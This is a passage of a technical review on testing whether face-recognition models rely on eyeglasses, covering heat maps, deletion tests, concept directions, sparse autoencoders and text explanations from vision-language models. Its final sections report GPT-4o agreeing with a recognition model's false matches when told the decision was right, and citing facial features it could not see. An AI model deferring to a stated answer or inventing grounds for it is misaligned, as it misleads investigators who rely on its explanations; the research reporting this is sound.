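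The blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, which spreads a single hot pixel into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its peak value. That is much wider than most eyeglass rims would be in a 112-pixel crop. Detecting reliance on glasses therefore needs finer detail, and Zhang and Günther note that such tasks may call for less blur, though this makes the maps noisier.

### Why Grad-CAM puts the heat in the wrong place

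Grad-CAM is a common method for explaining classifiers, and researchers have adapted it to face recognition by using the match score in place of a class score. It is fast but poor at locating something as small as a pair of glasses.

A convolutional network gradually shrinks the image to a coarse grid, which has 7 × 7 cells in the face models that Zhang and Günther studied. Each cell holds one number for each of many channels. Grad-CAM works out how strongly the score depends on each channel, averaged over the grid, and uses these averages as weights:

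H(cell) = Σ꜀ α꜀ · a꜀(cell), where α꜀ is the average of ∂s/∂a꜀ over all cells

It then stretches the 49 values to the size of the photograph, so that each one covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. This assumes that each value depends only on the pixels in its square.

Zhang and Günther tested that assumption by using FAME to look for the pixels that had to change to bring a single cell's values to zero. In a fairly shallow face network, each cell depended on a fixed local area. In deeper networks, with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face, but Grad-CAM would place their heat on the forehead and hair. In the same way, it could show evidence from the frames on the forehead, or evidence from the nose on the frames.

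The demonstration for faces is visual and uses one profile photograph in three networks, so it does not show how large the error usually is. But most people now use deep networks for recognition.

The averaging step causes a separate problem. It suits classifiers that pool the whole grid into one set of numbers, but face models keep the positions separate because recognition depends on where each feature is. A variant called Grad-CAM-Elementwise leaves out the averaging but still stretches the grid, so the misplacement remains.

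### Testing a heat map by removing pixels

Researchers usually compare heat-map methods with deletion and insertion tests. In Zhang and Günther's version, the deletion test removes the hottest 10% of pixels from the probe image, then the hottest 20% and so on, while leaving the gallery image unchanged. Each step measures how accurately the model verifies pairs at the original threshold. The final figure is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, accuracy falls sharply in the early steps, so a lower figure is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the hottest pixels first, so a higher figure is better.

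One test set was the AR Face database, where the "glass" condition means sunglasses, not ordinary eyeglasses. The table gives the results for the deepest of the three networks tested. It also gives the time each method took per pair, measured on a different set of photographs.

| Method | Deletion, % (lower is better) | Insertion, % (higher is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 77.9 | 0.5 |
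| Grad-CAM-Elementwise | 60.4 | 90.1 | 0.7 |
| CorrRISE | 58.4 | 91.2 | 10.6 |
| Feature-guided gradients | 58.1 | 83.7 | 13.7 |
| FAME | 56.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

FAME did best on both tests, but its lead over CorrRISE is small. Its larger lead over feature-guided gradients deserves some caution, because Zhang and Günther had to write their own version of that method from its published description. When Lu and colleagues tested their own code on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of news photographs, it scored almost the same as CorrRISE, at 24.2% against 24.5% for deletion and 86.3% against 86.8% for insertion. The two papers ran the tests differently, so their absolute figures are not comparable. For dissimilarity maps, feature-guided gradients did far better than CorrRISE on deletion, at 44.0% against 81.4%, so they are the more promising of the two for studying pairs that a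 system has rejected.

None of these figures measures whether a model relies on sunglasses. When dark lenses cover the eyes, a map can score well by correctly marking the nose and mouth as the regions that raise the match score. In one AR Face example, FAME's heat stayed around the nose and mouth at every level of blur, which Zhang and Günther cite as evidence that the method works despite sunglasses.

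The tests have a well-known flaw. A face with holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the image being unusual rather than from the missing pixels. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, identifies this as the reason different tests often give conflicting results about which method is best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results depend on the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them.

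The choice of replacement pixels is especially important around the eyes. If the eye region is hottest and the test fills the hottest pixels with black, the result looks rather like a pair of sunglasses. Recognition models react to sunglasses in their own right, as the previous section described, so filling the area with a blurred copy of itself would be safer when auditing a model for reliance on glasses.

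### The inpainting game

Deletion tests use the model itself to judge the heat map. Researchers can instead build images in which the right answer is known beforehand. Williford, May and Byrne did this in 2020 with the "inpainting game" in *Explainable Face Recognition*.

One test of these heat maps uses 561 photographs of 95 people. Image-generation software repaints one region at a time, such as the nose, the mouth or the eyebrows, to create a "doppelganger" who differs from the original person only in that region. The heat-map method then receives a probe, another photograph of the same person, and a doppelganger of that person. It has to mark the parts of the probe that make it more like the real person than the doppelganger. Only the repainted region can distinguish the two, so heat anywhere else is a mistake.

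The researchers tested each map by replacing the pixels it marked as hottest in the probe with pixels from a repainted version of the probe, then checking whether the model now identified the face as the doppelganger. The score is the share of cases in which the identity flips, at a fixed rate of wrongly marked pixels. A map can score well without covering the whole repainted region, since some of the repainted pixels may make no difference to identity.

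Williford and colleagues used three images because maps for ordinary pairs all look much the same. The eye region and nose dominate the similarity between almost any two photographs of the same person, so a map of that similarity shows little about finer differences. A pairwise map will also nearly always be hot where glasses sit, so heat there is weak evidence that the model relies on them.

The eyebrow results are the most relevant, because frames often run along the eyebrows. Two new methods, DISE and subtree EBP, did best overall. DISE covers small parts of the probe and measures the effect, much as CorrRISE does. Subtree EBP starts from the internal units that most affect the comparison and traces their activity back to the image. With a ResNet-101 network and 1% of the unchanged pixels wrongly marked, DISE flipped the identity in 72% of the eyebrow cases and subtree EBP in 7%. At 5%,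 the figures were 98% and 94%.

Williford and colleagues attribute the gap to the network not representing eyebrows separately from eyes. A method that works through the network's internal units therefore cannot separate them, but one that covers parts of the image can. Eyeglass frames could present the same problem if a network represents them together with the eyes behind them.

The game could use a set of three images only if the network could reliably tell the person from the doppelganger, which left 543 of the 3,648 sets for the ResNet-101. The results therefore come from the changes that were easiest for the network to detect. None of the eight regions was a pair of glasses, although an investigator could build a set for glasses by repainting the frames. Other researchers have since tested explanation methods on models with planted shortcuts. These tests can show whether a method detects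 a cue that a model should not be using.

### A model whose patch scores add up

All these methods try to explain a model after it has been trained. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) instead built a model, RRFNet, whose match score is a sum of contributions from small patches, so no separate explanation method is necessary.

The smaller version, RRFNet-28, cuts a 112 × 112 face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 × 28 pixels. The network processes each patch without access to the rest of the face and returns 512 numbers for it. The embedding of the whole face is the average of these patch embeddings. If fᵢ is the embedding of patch i in image A and gⱼ that of patch j in image B, the match score is

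match score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ fᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ gⱼ‖)

The top line has 33 × 33 = 1,089 products, one for each pair of patches. The sum of the products that involve patch i is that patch's exact contribution to the score.

The restriction has little effect on accuracy. RRFNet-28 averaged 95.1% accuracy over seven test sets, the same as an ArcFace model that the researchers trained on the same data. A version with 56 × 56 patches reached 95.7%.

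RRFNet-28 also produces its map much faster than the comparison method, xFace, which systematically covers parts of the face and measures how the embeddings change. RRFNet-28 took 0.29 seconds on an ordinary processor to compare two faces and produce the map. xFace needed 2,260 passes through an ArcFace model and 61 seconds to make one map, about 210 times as long. RRFNet-28 also did better on deletion and insertion tests that tracked the match score instead of accuracy. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, it scored 0.199 for deletion and 0.822 for insertion, compared with 0.282 and 0.787 for xFace. Its main drawback was longer training, which took 81 hours instead of 17.

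As a control, Ozturk and colleagues tested maps with random heat, which scored 0.658 on both tests. A method that directly calculates the gradient of the match score got 0.660 for insertion, no better than random, although its deletion score of 0.481 was clearly better. A good result on only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a map is right.

Even an exact sum can mislead someone checking whether a model relies on glasses. In the previous section's invented example, each person's glasses add a component of length 0.6 to the embedding. Suppose this component comes entirely from the patches that contain the glasses. When two strangers both wear glasses, the top line of the formula is 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46, and the map would clearly show that glasses supply 78% of it.

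When only one photograph shows glasses, they add nothing to the numerator of the match score. The score falls only because they lengthen that photograph's embedding, which increases the denominator. A map of the patch contributions would therefore not highlight the glasses, even though they caused a false non-match. CorrRISE should be able to detect this effect, because darkening the glasses would raise the score.

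RRFNet also explains only its own decisions. An organisation could consider it when choosing a new system, but could not use it to find out what a different model already in use relies on.

### Measuring how much heat falls on the glasses

People are easily swayed by a few striking heat maps, so it is better to measure the heat on the glasses across many photographs. A face parser, which labels each pixel as skin, nose, hair, eyeglasses and so on, can draw the outlines automatically. The calculation is then:

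heat ratio = (heat inside the outline / total heat) ÷ (pixels inside the outline / total pixels)

A ratio of 1 means that pixels on the glasses receive as much heat, on average, as pixels in the whole crop. For example, if the frames cover 500 of the 12,544 pixels in a 112 × 112 crop, or about 4%, and receive 10% of the heat, the ratio is about 2.5.

The ratio depends on what counts as the total. If the face fills 7,500 pixels and the background has no heat, counting only the face would reduce the ratio to 1.5. Investigators should therefore use one definition throughout and state it.

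The averages should also include only photographs that show glasses. If glasses receive an average of 10% of the heat in those photographs, but only one photograph in five shows them, the average across the whole collection is 2%. Dividing this 2% by the 4% that frames cover in photographs of wearers would give 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that glasses have little effect on the match score.

The ratio needs a baseline, because the area around the eyes tends to be hot anyway. One option is to lay the same outline over a photograph of the same person without glasses. If the ratio there is also about 2.5, the heat probably has little to do with the frames. It also helps to measure the frames separately from the lenses and, as in the editing tests, genuine pairs separately from impostor pairs.

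Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made heat maps for nine models, using 10 to 20 photographs of each of 1,000 celebrities, and ran a face parser with 19 labels. Their method is related to Grad-CAM, but they applied it to early layers, where the grid is much finer.

The small share of activated pixels that fall on glasses does not show that glasses matter little. Glasses account for between 0.85% and 1.15% of all activated pixels, depending on the model, and between 0.73% and 1.40% of the hottest 1% of pixels. These shares count pixels without weighting them by heat, and they are not adjusted for the area of the glasses. They are also averages over people with and without glasses, so they would be low even if a model relied heavily on the glasses of those who wear them.

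Comparing the two sets of figures partly corrects for this. Nearly the whole face counts as activated, so a region's share of all activated pixels is a rough guide to its area. People without glasses reduce both eyeglass shares by about the same proportion, so they have little effect on the ratio. For eyeglasses, the ratio of the share of the hottest pixels to the share of all activated pixels ranges from 0.8 to 1.3, and is above 1 in seven of the nine models. For the nose, it ranges from 1.7 to 3.6. Glasses therefore seem slightly hotter than average in most of these models, but much cooler than the nose.

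Individual results varied widely around these averages. Among the ten people the study lists separately, glasses made up from 0% to 15% of the hottest pixels. For the person with 15%, each eye accounted for only about 0.1%, compared with 0.6% to 2.3% for the others. Either this person often wore dark glasses, or the parser labelled the eyes behind the lenses as part of the glasses, in which case some of the heat attributed to the glasses belongs to the eyes.

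Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked that their maps find pixels that affect the match score. Blacking out the hottest 1% of pixels lowered the score by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. But the breakdown by layer is less reliable. For the first layer of one model, one table lists 21.06% for hair and another lists the same figure for the nose.

### Frames, eyes or a missing eye

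Heat around the eyes can come from the eyeglass frames or from the eyes behind them. It can also appear because an eye that the model would normally detect is hidden, for example by dark lenses or a strong reflection.

A heat map that highlights the eyes is not by itself a reason to suspect a spurious cue. In *Shape vs. Texture*, Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic faces that combined one person's three-dimensional shape with another's surface texture. The four recognition models they tested tended to match a face with the right texture and wrong shape better than one with the right shape and wrong texture. When the researchers covered parts of the faces, recognition by texture depended more on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape drew more evenly on the whole face.

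A model that favours texture will therefore tend to produce heat around the eyes, whether or not the person is wearing glasses. The result also gives a reason to suspect that a model relies on glasses, because frames add strong surface patterns to the region where these models use texture. The study did not test whether the models respond to frames and skin in the same way.

Changing the glasses in the photographs should affect the heat map differently for each of the three causes. If the model is using the eyes, the heat should remain when the person takes the glasses off. If it is using the frames, they should be hotter when two strangers wear identical pairs than when they wear different ones. If the cause is a missing eye, the heat should mostly disappear when the person wears the same frames with clear lenses.

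A model is likely to rely on both the frames and the eyes, and a blurred heat map may not separate the two. The edits from the previous section can then do so by changing only the frames or only the eyes.

### Cues that have no place on the map

A heat map can miss a cue that is spread across the whole image, such as the tint of the lighting, the noise of a particular camera or the blur of a cheap lens. If the same camera at a border gate took both photographs of a traveller, these cues could raise the match score without making any one region stand out.

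Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, made an early attempt to deal with this. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). They removed one band of frequencies at a time from both images and measured the change in the match score:

influence of band B = |s − s_B|

where s is the original score and s_B the score without that band. They then scaled the influences to add up to 1 and drew them as a bar chart.

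In Huber and Damer's examples, low and middle frequencies had the most influence and very fine detail had little. Removing the bands in order of influence increased the error rate faster than removing them at random, which suggests that the ranking was meaningful. Heavy glasses frames have sharp edges and form a large dark shape, so they probably affect many frequencies. The bar chart contains no information about position, so it cannot distinguish glasses from eyebrows or hair with similar patterns. Huber and Damer therefore meant it to be used alongside ordinary heat maps.

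The relationship between two photographs is also hard to show on a heat map. If the frames are hot in both images, the map does not distinguish whether the score rose because both people wear glasses of some kind or because the two pairs look alike. When only one photograph shows glasses, the relevant fact about the other is that the frames are missing, and the map can only mark this by colouring the bare skin around the eyes. An investigator who measures the heat inside an outline of the glasses cannot do so for that photograph.

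## Looking for an eyeglasses feature inside the model

Heat maps are poor at showing what two photographs have in common. The embeddings are a better place to look, because the system calculates the match score from them alone. If an investigator can find the part of an embedding that represents glasses, they can remove it from both embeddings and see how the score changes.

### Encoding glasses and using them

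A model encodes glasses if its embeddings contain information about whether a person is wearing them. It uses glasses if this information affects its match scores. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict an attribute from the embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues used a probe to detect eyeglasses.

A successful probe shows only that a model encodes glasses. In the invented example, the glasses component is perpendicular to every identity vector, so a probe could detect glasses perfectly whether the component's length was 0.6 or 0.05. But putting glasses on two strangers would raise their score from 0.10 to 0.34 if the length was 0.6, and only from 0.100 to 0.102 if it was 0.05.

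A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a probe detected sunglasses from ArcFace embeddings with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. But only 74 of its training photographs were labeled as showing sunglasses, and Tian and colleagues found that sunglasses change ArcFace's scores a great deal.

Research on language models shows that a model can encode information without relying on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information from BERT's internal numbers left its accuracy at predicting words at about 94%. Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it from 94% to 62%, while removing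 the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports similar results from synthetic tests, in which probes accurately detected properties that the model did not need.

The cosine similarity used to match faces depends on every part of the embeddings. Any consistent glasses component will therefore affect the match score at least slightly, and the question is how large the effect is. In a language model, by contrast, later layers can leave some internal information unused.

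### Finding a direction for glasses

The usual way to find a concept direction comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced a method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It was designed for classifiers, and one of its standard examples is whether stripes matter to a model's recognition of zebras. For a classifier that labels faces as "old" or "young", an investigator could use it to test for glasses like this:

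1. Collect a set of photographs with glasses and a set of random photographs. A few dozen can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the numbers at one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the photographs with glasses, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph x that belongs to the class "old", calculate how the model's raw score for "old" would change with a small step in the direction v.
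5. Report the share of these photographs for which the score would rise. This is the TCAV score.

The fourth step uses a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the model, which turns those numbers into the score for "old". A TCAV score of 0.9 means that moving f(x) a step towards glasses would raise the score for "old" in 90% of the photographs.

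Any two sets of photographs will produce some direction, even if they have nothing to do with glasses. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. When they tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was, its scores tracked that answer closely. But the score counts only whether each derivative is positive, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph would still give a score of 1.

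A recognition model has no class score to differentiate. An investigator could differentiate the match score instead, but the derivative can miss the most important effect. In the invented example, the derivative is zero for two strangers without glasses, even though putting glasses on both raises their match score by 0.24.

### Removing the direction from both embeddings

A better adaptation is to start with photographs that show glasses and remove the direction from both embeddings. If v has length 1, the new embeddings are:

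a′ = a − (a · v)v

b′ = b − (b · v)v

The investigator then compares cos(a′, b′) with the original match score, which splits into two parts:

match score = [a′ · b′ + (a · v)(b · v)] / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The term (a · v)(b · v) is the contribution of the glasses direction. For the invented strangers who both wear glasses, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and dividing by the lengths of the embeddings gives 0.26 of their score of 0.34. Removing the direction returns the score to 0.10, rather than 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08, because it also shortens both embeddings, so the rest of each counts for more.

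This method also works when only one photograph shows glasses, a case that an exact map of patch contributions would miss. In the invented example, removing the direction raises the genuine pair's score from 0.28 to 0.33, back above the threshold.

With a real model, the investigator has to estimate the direction. One simple estimate is the average change in the embedding when people put on glasses. The investigator should first check that glasses move most people's embeddings in a similar direction, using a measure like the one Leroy and colleagues proposed for other attributes.

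A more elaborate method, LEACE, removes an attribute with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula as

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

where μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how the embeddings vary around it. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the single direction in which wearers and non-wearers differ on average, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, the two groups have the same average embedding, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. This guarantee covers only the photographs used to fit LEACE.

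Non-linear probes can still detect an attribute after LEACE is used to remove it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to gender in ArcFace embeddings. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a non-linear probe's accuracy was 95.8% before and 96.0% after.

This is less serious for average match scores, because the average dot product of two strangers' embeddings depends only on the average embeddings of their groups, which LEACE makes equal. But false matches come from unusually high scores, and those can remain after LEACE. Suppose heavy frames push embeddings one way along some direction and rimless glasses push them the other way. The two effects cancel in the average, so LEACE doesn't remove them, and two strangers in heavy frames still get too high a match score. An investigator can reduce this problem by estimating a separate direction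 for each style of frame.

The test also needs a control, since removing any part of an embedding might change the scores. Elazar and colleagues removed random directions, but a single random direction in a 512-number embedding holds on average only 1/512 of its squared length, so removing it will hardly ever matter. A stricter control would be to remove the direction for another attribute, such as a beard, that accounts for about as much of the variation between embeddings as the eyeglasses direction does.

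### When the direction contains more than glasses

If older people wear glasses more often, a direction that separates wearers from non-wearers will also partly separate old from young. Suppose half the people in a collection are older, and 60% of the older people and 20% of the younger ones wear glasses. Then 75% of the wearers are older, compared with 33% of the non-wearers. The difference between the two groups' average embeddings contains the whole effect of glasses plus 42% of the effect of age. Removing this difference from the embeddings could lower the match score of two older strangers by removing their similarity in age, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the drop to glasses.

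He and colleagues studied this problem with four general-purpose vision models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. They proved that when two attributes are associated, no method can make one linearly undetectable both overall and within each group defined by the other without also destroying the linear information about the other. After LEACE, all four models still had detectable traces of the removed attribute within groups. None of the four was a face-recognition model, but the proof applies to embeddings of any kind.

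One solution is to remove only the differences within each group, such as those between older people with and without glasses. This suits an audit of how glasses change the model's response to a given face. Photographs of the same people with and without glasses, like those in MeGlass, go further by holding age, gender and other personal traits roughly constant.

To spot a mixed direction quickly, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting new photographs by how closely they align with it. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women. An investigator could sort photographs of people without glasses by the glasses direction. If older men ranked highest, the direction would contain age and gender as well.

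### Splitting an embedding into thousands of features

Finding a concept direction starts with examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the embeddings into many features, and a person then works out what each one represents. Rot and Grm tried this on face embeddings in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Todorov, Rot and colleagues, including Grm, published a more automated version in *SCOUT* in August 2026.

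SCOUT turns each 512-number embedding x into a list z of 8,192 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

x̂ = Σₙ zₙdₙ

Each dₙ is a direction in the embedding space, and zₙ is how strongly the feature is active in that photograph. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make x̂ as close to x as possible while allowing an average of only 32 active features per photograph. This limit encourages each feature to represent something specific. Todorov and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of four recognition models, using embeddings of about 17 million photographs.

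To find the features for a concept, SCOUT uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a written description. It picks the 1,024 photographs that fit the concept best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. Each feature then gets a selectivity score:

selectivity = share of the best-fitting photographs in which it is active − share of the worst-fitting photographs in which it is active

A feature that is active in 90% of the photographs with glasses and 5% of those without would score 0.85. SCOUT keeps the ten most selective features and, for each one, selects the 10,000 photographs of different people that activate it most strongly. It accepts the feature only if CLIP finds the concept in at least 80% of those photographs. This second check, called concept agreement, should reject a feature for old age that scored well only because many people in the glasses set were old, but a feature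 for older men in glasses could pass both checks.

SCOUT then tests an accepted feature by adding its direction to an embedding, with a strength α:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

Here d has length 1. A separate decoder turns the edited embedding back into a picture of a face, and CLIP scores the picture using descriptions that SCOUT did not use to find the feature. The attribute gain is the increase in this score. For eyeglasses, the gain was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, and the edited embedding had a similarity of 0.90 to the original embedding. StyleCLIP, which edits the image rather than the embedding, reached the same gain with a similarity of only 0.71.

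This is good evidence that the models encode glasses as a direction, and that moving an embedding along it changes little else. It doesn't show how far real glasses move an embedding in that direction, because Todorov and colleagues chose the distance. In the invented example, a glasses component of length 0.48 would also give a similarity of 0.90, and would raise the similarity between two strangers who both wore glasses from 0.10 to 0.27.

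Todorov and colleagues also measured how feature edits affect matching decisions. They took pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, edited one embedding in each pair with α = 1, and repeated this for every feature. They set the threshold beforehand at a false match rate of one in 100. Editing the most harmful feature raised the false non-match rate from 0.23% to 0.73%. They concluded that verification was "essentially unchanged", though this rate had roughly tripled. With a threshold as strict as NIST's, the scores of genuine pairs could fall less before the pairs were rejected.

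The experiment edited one image per pair and counted only false non-matches, so it did not test whether the model matches two strangers because both wear glasses. Counting false matches in the same setup would not have helped much, because a shared cue raises strangers' scores only when both wear glasses.

### An eyeglasses feature found by hand

In *FaceMINT*, an earlier project from the same university, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) started with photographs that really showed glasses. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 65,536 features, on the embeddings of two recognition models, AdaFace and SwinFace. They sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, and two reviewers independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most strongly. The two reviewers named a feature only if they agreed on what its photographs had in common.

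One SwinFace feature corresponded to eyeglasses. To check it, Rot and colleagues edited the glasses out of 16 photographs. The feature's average activation fell from 0.17 to 0.002, while the embeddings before and after the edit had an average similarity of 0.88. The number of active features fell only from 302 to 300. They took the small changes in the embeddings and the number of active features as a sign that the edits had switched off the intended feature without affecting the others.

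The count alone can't show that, since some features could switch off while others switch on or change in strength. The similarity suggests much more changed. SwinFace's embeddings had an average length of 1.36 in these photographs. If the feature's direction has length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, subtracting 0.17 times that direction could not have lowered the similarity below 0.99. Most of the drop to 0.88 must then have come from changes in other features, caused by either the glasses or side effects of the edit.

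The researchers' sampling method also suggests that the eyeglasses feature is incomplete. They sampled only features that were active in at most one photograph in 1,000, and glasses are surely more common than that. The feature probably covers only some wearers or some kinds of glasses, with the rest spread over other features. If removing it barely changed the match score, an investigator could not conclude that the model makes little use of glasses.

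### Testing strangers who both wear glasses

Adding a glasses feature to two strangers' embeddings would not fill the gap that SCOUT leaves. Adding enough of the same vector to any two embeddings makes them more alike, whether it represents glasses or nothing at all. The test has to start with real photographs of strangers in glasses and remove the direction:

1. Divide the people in a collection such as MeGlass into two halves. Use one half to estimate the glasses direction and the other half for testing.
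2. Form genuine and impostor pairs from the test half, with glasses in neither image, one or both, and record whether the frames are similar.
3. Set the threshold using the unaltered embeddings, and count the errors in each group.
4. Remove the glasses direction from every embedding and count the errors again at the same threshold.
5. Repeat the removal with the direction for another attribute, such as a beard.

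If the model uses glasses as a shortcut, then before any direction is removed, it should falsely match strangers who both wear glasses more often than strangers who don't. Removing the glasses direction, but not the other direction, should eliminate most of the excess. The scores of pairs without glasses should hardly change.

If the excess remains, glasses may be making strangers look alike by hiding or distorting their eyes, or the model may represent glasses in a way that one direction does not capture. Splitting the results by frame style would help test the second possibility.

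MeGlass is large enough for a moderately strict test. Half of its 1,710 people, with two photographs in glasses each, would give about 1.46 million impostor pairs in which both people wear glasses. If glasses had no effect, about 146 of these pairs would match at a false match rate of one in 10,000, but only about 15 would match at one in 100,000, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Some loss of accuracy would be normal after removing the eyeglasses feature. In the TEMPER experiments, removing gender or ethnicity brought the false match rates of different groups closer together but increased false non-matches. If accuracy fell on genuine pairs in which the person wears the same frames, that would suggest the frames had been helping the model.

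### Access and names

Removing a direction requires access to the embeddings and knowledge of how the system compares them. TCAV also needs the model's weights to calculate derivatives. Many commercial systems provide neither embeddings nor weights, and a direction found in one model can't be used directly on another because each model arranges its embeddings differently. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Todorov and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder in about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, although the decoder took about a day.

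These methods also depend on someone thinking of glasses or recognising them. TCAV needs a set of examples and SCOUT needs a written description, so neither will find a cue that nobody thinks to look for. FaceMINT starts from the features instead, but most of them had no obvious meaning, and the researchers sampled only 200 from each autoencoder, or 0.3% of the total.

Even the named features can be hard to interpret. When Rot and colleagues showed 89 people the photographs associated with some of them, 98% agreed with the name "infants", but only 25% agreed with "squinting" and 17% with "large forehead". Other features combined several attributes, such as "young male Asians" and "bald white men". A feature labeled "eyeglasses" could similarly represent glasses only on a particular kind of face.

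## Asking a vision-language model to explain a match in words

The methods covered so far produce scores, maps or directions that a person must interpret. A vision-language model answers in words, so an investigator can show it two photographs and ask why a recognition model matched them. This requires no access to weights or embeddings, and the answer might mention glasses even if nobody suggested them. The answer's value depends on what information the language model had about the recognition model's decision.

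### What the language model receives

In the simpler arrangement, the investigator sends both photographs to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, and asks it to explain the match. This model has no access to the recognition model's embeddings. At most, the investigator gives it the match score and the decision.

The alternative is to train a language model specifically to describe comparisons between faces. Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues took this approach in *VerLM* (January 2026). A face-recognition network turns each photograph into an embedding, and further layers convert the two embeddings into a form that a small language model, GPT-2, can use. VerLM's text can therefore draw on the kind of numbers that determine a match score.

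### Asking GPT-4o about AdaFace's decisions

*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, July 2025) compared face-recognition models with 38 general-purpose models on five photo datasets. The face-recognition models were far more accurate. On a dataset of 50,000 people, AdaFace accepted 99.3% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000, while the best general-purpose model accepted 50.2%.

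To study explanations, the researchers took 200 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and asked GPT-4o three questions about them. In the first, they named AdaFace, gave its match score and decision, and asked why the decision was right. In the second, they gave the score without naming AdaFace and asked why. In the third, they asked only whether the photographs showed the same person, and why. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct, out of 50 pairs of each kind.

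| AdaFace's decision | Name, score and decision given | Only score given | Neither given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| False match | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| False non-match | 10 | 38 | 50 |

When the question assumed that AdaFace was right, GPT-4o usually agreed. For false matches, it often described the differences between the faces correctly but still agreed that they matched.

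GPT-4o's answers about one false match show how little such answers can reveal about AdaFace. In its answer to the first question, GPT-4o wrote that AdaFace had matched the faces on eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions and had ignored hair, lighting and a cap. In its answer to the third, it listed eye spacing among the clear differences between the same two faces. AdaFace's decision had not changed, and GPT-4o had no information about how AdaFace had reached it.

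Grok-4, from xAI, had a similar problem. It described a match score of 0.2374 as low and cited it as further evidence that two faces belonged to different people. The people were different, but AdaFace had counted that score as a match.

### Describing the faces is not explaining the match

The main objection to these explanations is that they describe what the two faces have in common in the photographs, which may not be what the recognition model used. Suppose two recognition models both give a pair of strangers a score of 0.35, one because of their glasses and the other because of their noses. GPT-4o would receive the same photographs and score in both cases, so its explanation could not depend on which feature the recognition model had used.

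General-purpose models and face-recognition models also appear to use different parts of a photograph. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop from 112 to 250 pixels, which brought in hair, ears and shoulders, the share of genuine pairs accepted by the general-purpose model OpenCLIP rose from 65.0% to 81.7%, while the share accepted by the face-recognition model AdaFace fell from 99.1% to 77.3%.

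The model's explanation may not even describe the photographs accurately. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, a surveillance benchmark with many extreme head angles. Even when their verdicts were correct, the models often cited features that nobody could verify from the images. For one pair showing the same person, GPT-4o cited matching ears, eyebrows and eye shape, although one photograph showed the face in profile and the other from the front.

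Telling GPT-4o the recognition models' decisions as well as their scores raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 98.6% on impostor pairs and from 69.0% to 75.1% on genuine pairs. Its explanations did not consistently become more faithful, which an investigator who checked only its verdicts would have missed.

Sony, Jain and Ross also tried to measure the strength of an explanation. They converted each text into a list of numbers z and calculated a likelihood ratio:

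Λ(z) = P₀(z) / P₁(z)

P₀ describes how common such texts are among explanations of genuine pairs, and P₁ describes how common they are among explanations of impostor pairs. A high ratio of P₀ to P₁ means that the text reads like an explanation of a genuine pair, but every feature it mentions could still be invented. The researchers therefore call the ratio a proxy for reliability, not a measure of faithfulness.

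### Training on explanations: VerLM

VerLM has access to embeddings but may not have learned to report what they contain. To create its training texts, Hannan and colleagues had Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, describe individual photographs from VGGFace2, a large collection of faces. They paired the photographs at random, told Llama whether each pair showed the same person, and had it combine the two descriptions into an explanation. They made two sets of 79,771 pairs, one with explanations averaging about 53 words and the other about 122.

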